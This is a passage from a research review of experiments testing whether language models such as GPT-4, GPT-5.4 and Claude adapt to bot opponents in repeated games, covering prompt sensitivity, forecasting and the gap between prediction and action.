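In one test, Pal and colleagues added to the prompt that the interaction would end after each round with a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as this probability rose. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, but it played the same way at all four values, so it seems to have reacted to the mention of a probability and not to its size.

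The researchers criticize Claude for playing Forgiver throughout, which is partly unfair. Against grim trigger, constant cooperation earns more than constant defection at the three lower values, and at 0.5 both earn 6 points on average. Starting with cooperation was therefore reasonable across the whole range, although an opponent that always defects can earn 5 and 1 points in alternate rounds against Forgiver.

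In another test, players scored 10 points each if both cooperated and x each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 + x and the cooperator 0. As x rose from 0 to 10, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection. Claude kept playing Forgiver up to x = 9 and switched to tit-for-tat at x = 10, where mutual defection scores as much as mutual cooperation and cooperating with a retaliator therefore gains nothing. GPT-5 evidently used the payoffs, while Claude seems to have acted more from habit.

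Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt moved Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to constant or nearly constant defection, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. Constant defection scores badly against tit-for-tat, so the extra sentence could make a model look much worse at adapting to that bot.

But the models didn't always give the textbook answer. In games between models that lasted exactly ten rounds, the standard backward induction argument recommends defecting in every round. Only GPT-5 defected at all, and only in the last round. The other four cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does. Neither recall of the standard argument nor a correct calculation can explain this.

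Pal and colleagues also asked the models for strategies based on the last two rounds, because researchers have published much less about strategies with that much memory. They checked whether each model's strategy cooperated fully with a copy of itself and gave no opponent a way to gain by playing differently. In an endless game, all five models met this standard with one round of memory, but only Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did with two. This result would fit with the models relying on published work, but the two-round version also requires 21 replies instead of five, which leaves more room for mistakes.

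### The same persona in prose, bullets and a table

None of these prompts involved play against bots. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a random bot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. The prompt told the model that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote this persona as prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran 30 games for each version.

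Against the constant cooperator, the model earned 2.00 more points per round with the table version than with the prose version, and 1.46 more than with the bulleted version. Defecting against this bot earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2.00 is the largest possible gap. The model must therefore have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the prose. With the bullets, it defected in about 27% of rounds.

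With the table version, the agent scored a perfect 50 points per game against the cooperating bot. But it defected from round 1, before the bot had made any moves, so it can't have learned to do this from the bot's play. The table version also produced the least cooperation across all four bots. With the prose version, the agent didn't exploit the cooperator, so an experimenter who used only one version could report either perfect exploitation or none.

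Ye and colleagues report their largest difference in games between two copies of the same model, where GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with bullets than with prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test on one model is weak evidence of how sensitive another will be.

Calling the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" also raised cooperation compared with the usual labels. Changing the history's format between a table and a narrative, with or without summary statistics, made little difference. Most of these changes shifted payoffs by less than 0.2 points a round and cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2 may have read every version equally well, or it may have made little use of the history.

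### Altered payoffs and new labels

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best response to any bot unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and labelled the moves Option A and Option B. They ran 1,800 games between copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large, in five languages. All three models cooperated more at the two higher scales than at the lowest, though Mistral's cooperation hardly changed, while Claude's rose by about 25 percentage points.

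Neither a memorized rule nor a correct calculation would produce this effect by itself. The size of the numbers seems to have influenced the models directly. But both players were language models, so each may also have been responding to a more cooperative partner.

A stronger test makes the familiar answer wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) sets up four versions of each game:

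1. the standard game,
2. the same payoffs with a new story and new labels,
3. a new story with shifted numbers,
4. payoffs that make the result usually seen in people unprofitable.

In the fourth version of the repeated dilemma, cooperation earns more whatever the other player does. The study classifies a model as following the payoffs, following the familiar script, or mixing the two. It separately tests whether the model can name the game, and one version names the game in the prompt. If a model recognizes the game but follows the altered payoffs, recognition hasn't determined its choice. The repeated dilemma is a weak case for this test, though, because a model that cooperates out of habit would also appear to follow the new payoffs. And since cooperation always earns more, the model doesn't need to know anything about its opponent.

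In rock-paper-scissors, the names of the moves can bias a model's choices even if it knows nothing about the opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the names because models tend to favour certain words, letters and numbers. The models then played 40 rounds against a program that reasons at a fixed level. The new labels reduce this bias, but a model can still recognize the game from the payoffs. A model may also give the same answer after the payoffs change, as Zheng and colleagues found when they raised the payoff for winning with rock.

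### Named, unnamed and misnamed bots

Experiments that present the same bot with and without its name appear to be rare. Buscemi and colleagues come close, with software that can give a player its opponent's personality, "cooperative" or "selfish". But they state in one place that players never received this information, and elsewhere report results for players who did. They report that Mistral Large's results varied less when the players knew, but give no clear measure of whether they played better. The opponents were also language models, and "selfish" doesn't specify a rule from which a player could compute a best response.

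Cross and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment is more informative, because GPT-4o's win rate rose sharply against several bots when the prompt described their rules. But those descriptions contained everything the agent needed to know, so the comparison doesn't show how much a famous name would help.

A better experiment would include two familiar bots and an invented one. The invented bot could cooperate in the first two rounds and then cooperate only if the player's last two moves were different. The best reply is to alternate, starting with defection, but also defect in the last round. The table gives the best score over ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the score of a player that believes a false name throughout.

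| Bot | Best score | False name | Score if the player believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | Always cooperate | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 50 | Tit-for-tat | 32 |
| Invented bot | 42 | Tit-for-tat | 7 |

Each bot would appear in three kinds of prompt: without a name, with the correct one and with the false one. Since the invented bot has no familiar name, the correct prompt would have to state its rule. Another version should state the rules of the familiar bots without naming them, which would separate the effect of a famous name from that of knowing the rule. The experiment would need both familiar bots because a habitual cooperator already does almost as well as possible against tit-for-tat. The possible results would mean different things:

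| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model plays well against all three unnamed bots and soon rejects false names | It infers rules from the history, including new ones |
| It plays well against the familiar bots without their names, but needs to be told the invented rule | It matches the history to strategies it already knows |
| It plays well only when correctly informed, and keeps believing false names | It relies on the label and ignores the history |
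| It needs the correct information, but rejects false names when the moves contradict them | It can check a rule but has trouble thinking of one |
| It plays badly against the invented bot even when told the rule | It has trouble predicting from the rule or working out the best reply |
| It plays the same way whatever the bot or name | It has a fixed habit, possibly because it recognizes the game |

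A player has no reason to doubt a false name at first, so believing it isn't a mistake. Suppose the prompt describes tit-for-tat as a bot that always cooperates. A sensible player defects in rounds 1 and 2, sees the bot defect in round 2 and realizes the name is wrong. If it then cooperates from round 3 to round 9 and defects in round 10, it finishes with 29 points, compared with 14 for a player that keeps trusting the name and defects in every round.

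Live play alone would leave some results unclear, because a model that never defects can't tell tit-for-tat from the bot that always cooperates. The experiment should also ask the model for forecasts and moves in recorded games where the player has already defected at least once. Showing the same record under different names would reveal how much the name changes the forecast, with a meaningless name as a control. Games against the invented bot would need to last more than ten rounds to give the model a fair chance to learn the bot's rule. Raising the temptation payoff to 7 would show whether a model that correctly identifies tit-for-tat works out its reply or repeats the usual advice.

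## Battle of the Sexes: predicting an alternating partner without matching it

GPT-4's refusal to forgive was hard to fault in the prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection is the best response to many bots. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players have different favourites but score only if they pick the same option, so refusing to adjust loses a player points. Akata and colleagues used this game to show that GPT-4 could predict an alternating bot's moves and still not match them.

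### What taking turns is worth

Suppose a player earns 2 points for matching on their favourite option, 1 for matching on the other and 0 for a mismatch. Over ten rounds against a partner who alternates, matching every time earns 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 points, while always choosing the favourite earns 5 × 2 = 10. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs of 10 and 7 instead of 2 and 1, these totals become the 85 and 50 points given earlier. The table compares them with other ways the ten rounds could go.

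| Pattern over ten rounds | Football fan | Ballet fan |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose football | 100 | 70 |
| Both take turns | 85 | 85 |
| Football fan insists, ballet fan alternates | 50 | 35 |
| Both choose at random in equilibrium proportions | 41 on average | 41 on average |
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |

In the random equilibrium, each player picks its own favourite with a probability of 10/17, and the two make the same choice in slightly less than half of the rounds. Taking turns gives each player about twice as many points. The pair earns 170 points in total whether they take turns or always go to the football, but taking turns divides the points equally. Once two players are alternating, neither can gain by breaking the pattern, because a mismatch scores nothing. They can also reach this pattern without talking, since each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. Akata and colleagues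 cite four studies, published between 2001 and 2018, as evidence that people often do.

Matching the bot is the best response even for a completely selfish player, because the bot alternates no matter what the other player does.

### GPT-4 against the alternating bot

As in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 was told the number of rounds and answered with a single letter. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model return its most likely answer. The bot alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so it matched the bot in five of them and earned 50 points. Llama 2 and two GPT-3-family models also chose their preferred option in every round, while Claude 2 chose the other option once.

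Changing the prompt made no difference. The researchers tried three pairs of letters as labels, gave payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and randomised the order of the options, and GPT-4 matched the bot half the time in every combination. Presenting the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project didn't help either. When the researchers gradually shifted GPT-4's higher payoff from matching on football to matching on ballet, it switched from always choosing football to always choosing ballet, so it was responding to the payoffs and not to a particular letter.

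They then asked GPT-4 to predict the bot's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 onwards as a player in the game, and from round 3 onwards when the prompt described the game as one between two other players. The bot chose football in the odd rounds, so always predicting football would be correct in those rounds. The first correct predictions of ballet are more informative, and they came in round 6 when GPT-4 was a player and round 4 when it was an observer.

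Finally, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the bot's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 matched the bot in eight of ten rounds. They date the start of GPT-4's alternation to round 5 in the published paper and to round 6 in their 2023 preprint. Both fit the same moves, because GPT-4 chose football in round 5, as it had been doing, and first chose ballet in round 6. The prompt also improved GPT-4's coordination with human players.

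The published results for games with the roles reversed make the prompt look less reliable. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which GPT-4 matched each bot.

| Bot | GPT-4 as football fan | GPT-4 as ballet fan | Predicting first, as football fan | Predicting first, as ballet fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks GPT-4's favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Always picks the other option | 60% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
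| Alternates | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30% |

As the ballet fan, GPT-4 did worse against the alternating bot when it predicted first. Matching in three rounds earns at most 30 points, compared with 50 for always choosing ballet. The two roles differ only in the names of the options, so a player that had understood the pattern should do equally well in either. Asking for a prediction first did help against the bot that always picks the other option, in both roles. Each figure appears to come from one ten-round game, so the table can't show how often the prompt would help across different wordings.

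### Which explanations survive

GPT-4 could eventually predict the bot's moves, so it hadn't simply failed to see the pattern. By insisting on football, it failed to match the bot in five ballet rounds and lost 35 points. It lost 14 of those points in rounds 2 and 4, when its forecasts as a player were still wrong. It lost the other 21 in rounds 6, 8 and 10, when it could predict the bot correctly if asked.

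But the forecasts came from separate runs, and a model that forecasts well on request may not forecast at all when prompted only for a move. The correct forecasts therefore show that GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves from the record, but they don't show that it made a forecast and ignored it when choosing its own moves.

One-letter forecasts also don't show how confident the model was. A prediction of ballet shows only that the model considered ballet the likelier option, but a football fan does better by choosing ballet only if the partner will choose it with a probability above 10/17, or about 59%. If the model gave ballet a 55% chance, football would still be the better move, and continuing to choose it would be consistent with the forecast. It would be odd for a good forecaster to remain that unsure by round 10, when the bot had alternated perfectly, but the plotted predictions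 don't rule it out.

The move-counting program described earlier would also keep choosing football, because football earns an average of 5 points and ballet 3.5 if the partner picks each option half the time. If the payoffs changed in favour of ballet, it would switch to constant ballet. GPT-4 did the same in the robustness checks, so changing the payoffs can't distinguish a stubborn player from one who optimises with a poor forecast. The prediction tests can tell them apart, because a player who only counts frequencies would never predict the alternation correctly for six rounds in a row.

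A strong preference for its own option can't fully explain GPT-4's behavior. As the football fan, it gave way in six rounds to a bot that always chose ballet. As the ballet fan, though, it chose ballet in all ten rounds against a bot that always chose football, and earned nothing.

The single-letter format may have contributed to GPT-4's failure to match its partner, because it left the model no room to work anything out before answering. The predict-first prompt both elicited a forecast and added an intermediate step, and either could explain the improvement. A prompt that gave GPT-4 the same room to write without asking about the partner would help separate the two effects.

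The game's short length is a weaker explanation for GPT-4's failure to match the alternating bot. Three ballet rounds remained after its forecasts became correct, so it had time to act on them. A longer game would still be useful, because GPT-4 took several rounds to switch to ballet even with the bot that always chose it, and it might eventually have matched the alternating bot too.

The results fit best with GPT-4 failing to use available information when choosing a move. They don't establish whether it predicted its partner's move and then disregarded the prediction, or made no prediction unless asked.

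### How little the task requires

The transition counter, which records what the bot does after each of its own moves, needs three rounds to learn this pattern. The table shows the counter's moves when it starts every tally at 1 and chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. F stands for football and B for ballet. GPT-4's sequence with the predict-first prompt follows from its match rate, the number of times it chose football, and the round when it began to alternate.

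| Player | Rounds 1 to 10 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating bot | F B F B F B F B F B | – |
| GPT-4 | F F F F F F F F F F | 50 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | F F F F F B F B F B | 71 |
| Transition counter | F F F B F B F B F B | 78 |
| Best response | F B F B F B F B F B | 85 |

Before round 4, the counter has recorded ballet following football once, so it gives ballet a probability of 2/3. That is above the required 59%, so it chooses ballet. It misses only round 2, when no earlier round could have shown that the bot would alternate.

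Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested two general learning algorithms, neither designed for turn-taking, in several games, including a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 4 and 2. Both learned to match an alternating partner, although they work very differently.

One Bayesian algorithm predicts the partner's next move with the same formula as the move-counting program, but keeps a separate tally for each combination of the two players' last moves. It then looks up to eight rounds ahead and picks the first move of the best plan. Nothing in it refers to fairness, and unlike GPT-4, which was told the payoffs, it had to learn them by playing. Poland and Hutter generally ran it for 100 rounds. When two copies played each other, they learned to take turns.

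The other algorithm makes no forecast. It has 16 lookup tables, each of which gives a move for each of the four combinations of the players' last moves. One table always picks the option the partner didn't choose last time, which is enough to match the alternating bot. The algorithm follows one table for a while, records its score, and increasingly favours the tables that have scored well, while still trying the others occasionally. It does learn to match the bot, but slowly, and Poland and Hutter gave it 20,000 rounds.

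Because this algorithm succeeds without predicting anything, matching an alternating partner is not evidence that a player has modelled the partner. A player that always alternates out of habit, starting with its favourite, would also earn the full 85 points against this bot, but it would earn only 50 of the possible 100 against a partner that always picks the player's favourite. Akata and colleagues' three bots work well as a set because no fixed sequence of moves does well against all of them.

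Poland and Hutter also included a stubborn partner, which yields only after the other player has insisted three times in a row. The table-based algorithm learned to insist until the partner yielded, while the Bayesian one settled for the partner's favourite. So insisting for a few rounds can be a reasonable test of whether a partner will yield. That could justify GPT-4's first few moves, but by round 6 the bot had returned to ballet on schedule every time.

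### Newer models and other partners

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this failure by GPT-4 as its example of how language models behave in coordination games. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most later experiments changed the partner as well as the model, so they don't show whether newer models would fail in the same way.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran the closest experiment. Their open-weight models played the Battle of the Sexes against partners that always chose the same option. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs had an average regret of 0.21 points a round. Mixtral 8x7B's regret was about 2.06 with a basic prompt and 2.08 when asked to predict its partner's move first. Llama 3 70B's was 1.39 with a question-and-answer prompt, and 1.61 or 3.44 with two versions of the predict-first prompt. If the payoffs were again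 10 and 7, a player that always insisted on its preferred option would average 3.5, so the 3.44 result looks very much like insistence. These partners are even easier to predict than an alternating one, and the games were long, so it is doubtful that the predict-first prompt is a general remedy or that ten rounds were simply too few.

When Llama 3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its loss rose from 1.39 to 2.48 points a round. Adding three worked examples reduced the loss to 0.53, still more than twice the simple program's.

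DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did much better, losing only 0.13 points a round against the constant partners. Always insisting on the favourite option can't produce this result, because it would earn nothing against a partner that always picks the other option. The model's loss of just 0.05 against a tit-for-tat partner is much weaker evidence of adaptation. In this game tit-for-tat copies the player's last option, so insisting on the favourite produces a match in every round after the first. Insisting is therefore the best response, and GPT-4's habit of doing so would have scored almost perfectly.

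*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 38 games included two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, and some conditions used scripted partners. The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso treats this narrow range as a sign of shared competence, but a shared weakness can also produce similar scores. The rates combine several games and partners, and one of the games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by not matching the other. A model could reach 0.7 or more overall and still match an alternating partner only half the time. In the scripted condition, the frontier models also played each game just once with each partner. Affonso has published the full data, so it should be possible to calculate a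 separate score for each scripted partner.

Results are mixed when two language models play each other. Buscemi and colleagues paired copies of the same model for ten rounds with payoffs of 10 and 7. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Telling the models to be selfish sharply reduced coordination. Their follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), let the players exchange messages, and the results varied far more between languages and models than in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither experiment tests the same ability as the alternating bot, because two models can coordinate by always choosing one player's favourite, and players who can talk may agree on a pattern without inferring it.

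It is therefore unknown whether the best models of 2025 and 2026 still fail against an alternating partner. There is some reason to expect that they don't, because Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 learned to beat rock-paper-scissors bots whose next move depended on their last one. Alternation is the same kind of rule, without the random departures those bots made. But the models had no favourite option to give up in rock-paper-scissors, and a model that predicts well enough to win that game might still not concede in this one.

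A new test would be cheap to run. It should use all three of Akata and colleagues' bots, put the model in both roles, and ask the model for the probability of its partner's next move in separate copies of the same rounds. A fourth bot could repeat a cycle of choosing football twice and then ballet twice. A model that takes turns because its training text describes people doing so would match the ordinary alternating bot but not this one.

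## Whether stated predictions drive choices

In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 matched an alternating partner more often when it had to predict the partner's move first, at least in one role. The prediction may have produced the better moves, but to test this, an experimenter has to change the prediction and see whether the move changes too.

### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a seeker in hide-and-seek sees that its opponent has chosen action 1 in eight of the last ten rounds. It forecasts action 1 and then chooses action 1, the best response to that forecast. The forecast may have caused the choice. But a seeker that copies the opponent's most common action would make the same choice, and if asked for a forecast, it could base one on the same record. In that case the history causes both the forecast and the choice, and changing the forecast would not change the choice.

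The model may also be likely to choose a particular move before it writes its forecast, and then write a forecast that justifies that move. Asking for the forecast first doesn't rule this out, although it does allow the forecast to influence the move, because a language model can draw on anything it has already written.

With only two actions, a simple tendency can also look like reasoning. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, write down the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next action, the best reply and then its own move. The move matched the stated best reply in all 2,000 decisions. When the model was the hider, who should avoid the predicted action, its stated best reply fitted its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions. When it was the seeker, who should match the predicted action, the reply fitted in only 394 of 1,000, fewer than the 500 expected by chance.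 The model seems to have tended to name the opposite of its prediction in both roles, so testing it only as the hider would have suggested that it was reasoning from prediction to move.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, chose moves that fitted its own forecasts in all 54 decisions under each of three prompts. It therefore did not make the mistake that Qwen made, but it could still have based both the forecast and the move on the history of play, without using the forecast to choose the move.

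### Changing the forecast

The simplest test compares how a model plays when it is asked to predict its opponent's play and when it is not. If the model plays better when asked, the prediction may be the reason, but the improvement could also come from the extra writing or from the reminder that the opponent matters.

A stronger test keeps the history the same and replaces the forecast with either the true probability of the bot's next move or a true probability taken from a different game. The second, shuffled forecast looks just as plausible in the prompt but is often wrong for the current round. The table shows how regret should change for three kinds of player, compared with a prompt that contains no forecast.

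| Player | True forecast | Shuffled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Uses what the forecast says | Lower regret | Usually higher regret |
| Ignores the forecast | No change | No change |
| Only benefits from the reminder to consider the opponent | Lower regret | Equally lower regret |

Suppose the opponent will choose action 1 with probability 0.8, and a seeker forecasts 0.4 and chooses action 0. Its regret is 1.2. If it switches to action 1 when the prompt gives the true value of 0.8, the supplied forecast has changed its move and its regret falls to zero. If it still chooses action 0, it isn't using the correct forecast it was given.

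Regret matters here because the number of changed moves doesn't show whether the changes helped. A model could change many moves in response to a supplied forecast and gain nothing.

These tests show whether a model can use a forecast it is given, but not whether it makes one without being prompted. Researchers can investigate this more directly by examining or altering a model's internal states, or by removing sentences from its reasoning. Das and Dube track the forecast and the choice after each sentence of the reasoning.

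### Asking for a forecast first

Xie and colleagues ran the first kind of test in live play. Each condition had 20 matches of 50 rounds, and a player who guesses averages 0 points a match. Three of their six bots have beliefs about the other player that the researchers can read directly:

- ToM0 estimates how often the other player picks each action.
- ToM1 treats the other player as a ToM0 that is learning about it.
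- ToM2 allows for the other player being either a ToM0 or a ToM1.

The other three are a bot that favours one action, a bot that learns which actions have worked well, and a win-stay lose-shift bot, which repeats its action after a win and changes it after a loss.

ToM2 was hard to beat, and larger model size alone didn't help. Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 13.0 points per match as seeker and 16.1 as hider, more than the 3-billion-parameter version did.

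The researchers then compared asking the agent only for an action with also asking it for the opponent's strategy and next action, and the best reply. The table shows how the longer answer changed the score.

| Model | Bot | Role | Change in points per match | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ToM2 | Seeker | +1.7 | −1.2 to 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | ToM2 | Hider | +9.0 | 3.9 to 14.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | ToM2 | Seeker | +2.1 | −1.0 to 5.4 |
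| Qwen3.6-35B | ToM2 | Hider | −1.0 | −6.9 to 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Win-stay lose-shift | Seeker | −26.8 | −30.4 to −22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Win-stay lose-shift | Hider | −31.9 | −34.0 to −29.6 |

GPT-5.4 won about 4.5 more rounds out of 50 as hider when it gave the longer answer. Its gain as seeker could be chance. These results don't prove that the longer answer works better for hiders than for seekers, because the intervals for the two gains overlap slightly and Xie and colleagues didn't test the difference between the roles.

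It is also unclear whether the gain came from the strategy estimate, the forecast or just the extra text in the longer answer. GPT-5.4 played these matches with its reasoning turned off, so the added fields were the only text it could write before choosing.

Qwen2.5-32B's large losses may have little to do with forecasting. If the win-stay lose-shift bot always follows its rule, a player can beat it without forecasting by alternating between the two actions. When a seeker matches the bot, the bot loses and switches its action, and an alternating seeker switches too. Alternating also works for a hider. In either role, the player wins every round after the first, for a score of 48 or 50. A player that always repeats its action loses at least 49 of the 50 rounds. In one condition, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 in all 20 matches when asked only for an action. The longer answer may therefore have lowered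 the 32B model's score by disrupting a pattern that happened to work.

The Qwen2.5 runs are also hard to compare because they took place at different times and differed in more than the requested answer. One of the longer prompts confusingly asked the hider for its opponent's next "hiding action", although the opponent was the seeker, but this wording can't explain the loss as seeker.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, by Sohail and colleagues, reports a more consistent benefit from predicting first. They used an inspection game, in which the model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when there is an inspection and shirking when there isn't. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices over 150 rounds and took into account that the employee was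 also learning from the employer's choices.

| Model | Pay per round, choice only | Pay per round, predicting first | Accuracy of its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 cents | 22.4 cents | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 cents | 25.1 cents | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 cents | 27.8 cents | Better than chance |

All three models earned much more when they predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Most of the benefit came from giving up a predictable habit, which doesn't require an accurate forecast. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in about 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 95%, so the employer could learn to inspect them. When they had to predict first, DeepSeek worked in 40% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 47%. The published formulas and scores imply that a player who guesses earns about 25 cents a round, so DeepSeek improved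 to the level of guessing and Gemini didn't quite reach it.

The models' moves seem to have followed their forecasts. A player that always gives the best reply to its forecast makes the right choice exactly as often as the forecast is right. The three models made the right choice in about 45%, 50% and 56% of rounds, which fits forecasts that were worse than, equal to and better than chance, respectively. But the paper is unclear about whether the models chose their own moves. One passage describes the model making its choice after the forecast, while another suggests that the procedure used the forecast to select the choice. If the procedure selected the choice, the forecasts drove the moves by design, and the experiment can't show whether the models would have used them.

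Sohail and colleagues also fitted several learning models to the choices. When DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 predicted first, the best fit changed from a model that learns only from its own payoffs to one that tracks the opponent. This is weak evidence of a deeper change in how they reason, because a prompt that asks for a prediction and then a reply already instructs the player to do what the opponent-tracking model does. The payoff-learning model also described the original play badly. In its simulations, DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% in the actual games.

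The benefit didn't carry over fully to rock-paper-scissors. DeepSeek played 40-round games against bots that reasoned at three different levels, and predicting first didn't noticeably change its average score. But its score per round fell by 0.12 points for each extra level of bot reasoning when it predicted first, compared with 0.23 when it didn't. Since the average stayed about the same, better results against the most sophisticated bot must have come with worse results against the simplest.

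GPT-5 beat both DeepSeek and people in these games without having to state a forecast, and it scored higher as the bots became more sophisticated. It could reason before answering, so it may have made forecasts that the researchers never saw. The researchers' fitted model suggests that GPT-5 identified the bots' levels more accurately than people did, but the only evidence for this is the moves. GPT-5 also had a written record of the last ten rounds, which the human players did not have.

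### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

A model may predict well and still play badly. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another player's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to that behaviour functional theory of mind. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret. They also calculate the regret of a program that plays the best reply to each of the model's predictions. The difference between this regret and the model's own is the belief-action gap, the points the model loses by not acting on its predictions.

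Their simplest experiment used rock-paper-scissors against a bot that made the same move in all 100 rounds. A player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1 point per round.

| Player | Correct forecasts | Regret if a program replies to the forecasts | Regret of the player's own moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
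| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 70B correctly predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played no better than guessing. Its belief-action gap was 0.92 points a round. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes results like this as a knowing-doing gap.

The word "knowing" may overstate what Llama 2 did. Riemer and colleagues obtained these forecasts by having the model complete a sentence about the other player's choice, after a record containing many sentences with the same ending. A model trained to continue text can do this by repeating that ending. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when they asked it the question directly, and to 33.5%, the level of guessing, when they asked it to think step by step. Its step-by-step moves were better than guessing, with a regret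 of 0.65. Some of the gap between forecasts and moves therefore comes from differences between the prompts. The model may never have made a comparable forecast when it was asked for a move.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the opposite gap, playing almost perfectly although fewer than two thirds of its forecasts were correct. Those forecasts can't have determined its moves, because the best replies to them would have lost far more points. It may have made better forecasts while reasoning about its move, or just chosen the move that kept winning. Either way, a model that answers a separate prediction question poorly may still be able to adapt.

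Riemer and colleagues tested whether a model could use its own forecasts by putting them in the prompt. Mixtral's regret was 0.88 with a plain question and 0.64 when the prompt included its forecasts, which were right 92% of the time. A program that followed the same forecasts would have had a regret of 0.12, so Mixtral seems to have used only some of the information in them.

Giving Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move helped less than one might expect. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, still worse than the simple program's 0.08. In the Battle of the Sexes, its regret fell only from 1.39 to 1.34. Regret also stayed high in the prisoner's dilemma, at 0.84, but that is weak evidence of how the model used the forecast, because defecting against these bots is best whatever they do next.

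The most revealing version removed the record of earlier rounds but kept the payoffs and the opponent's next move, which are all the model needs to win at rock-paper-scissors. The moves had neutral names, so ordinary knowledge of the game was no help. The model's regret rose to 1.28, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers restored the history and removed the payoffs, its regret was only 0.10. With the history, the model could do well by repeating moves that had been winning. It evidently relied on that record much more than on working out a reply to the move it had been told about.

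### Supplying the opponent's belief

GPT-5.4 made much better use of supplied information. Xie and colleagues took 54 decisions from six recorded matches against ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2. Before GPT-5.4 made each forecast and chose an action, they gave it a value for the opponent's belief, meaning the probability that the opponent assigned to the model choosing action 1. This value was GPT-5.4's own estimate, the true value from the simulator or a shuffled value.

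| | Own estimate | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agreed with the best move | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |
| Squared error of the action forecast | 0.043 | 0.015 |

The belief in the prompt affected GPT-5.4's choices, and the model followed it even when it was wrong. Regret with the true belief was 0.187 points a round lower than with the model's own estimate (95% interval 0.105 to 0.270) and 0.296 points lower than with a shuffled belief (95% interval 0.197 to 0.391). Regret was therefore about 0.11 points a round higher with shuffled beliefs than with the model's own estimates.

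However, using the true belief takes only one step. An opponent that expects action 1 will tend to avoid it when hiding and choose it when seeking, so the model's best reply is action 0 in both cases. The model can score well by always choosing the action the opponent doesn't expect, without working out how the opponent formed that expectation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple rule could explain the result.

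GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer the belief. In another 24 matches, with 216 scored decisions, its belief reports had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of 0.5. That guess is hard to beat because these bots' beliefs were usually close to 0.5. A model could correctly tell whether a belief was above or below 0.5 and still have a larger error because it exaggerated the difference. But in the first experiment, GPT-5.4 chose the best move only two thirds of the time with its own estimates, so its problem was not just exaggeration.

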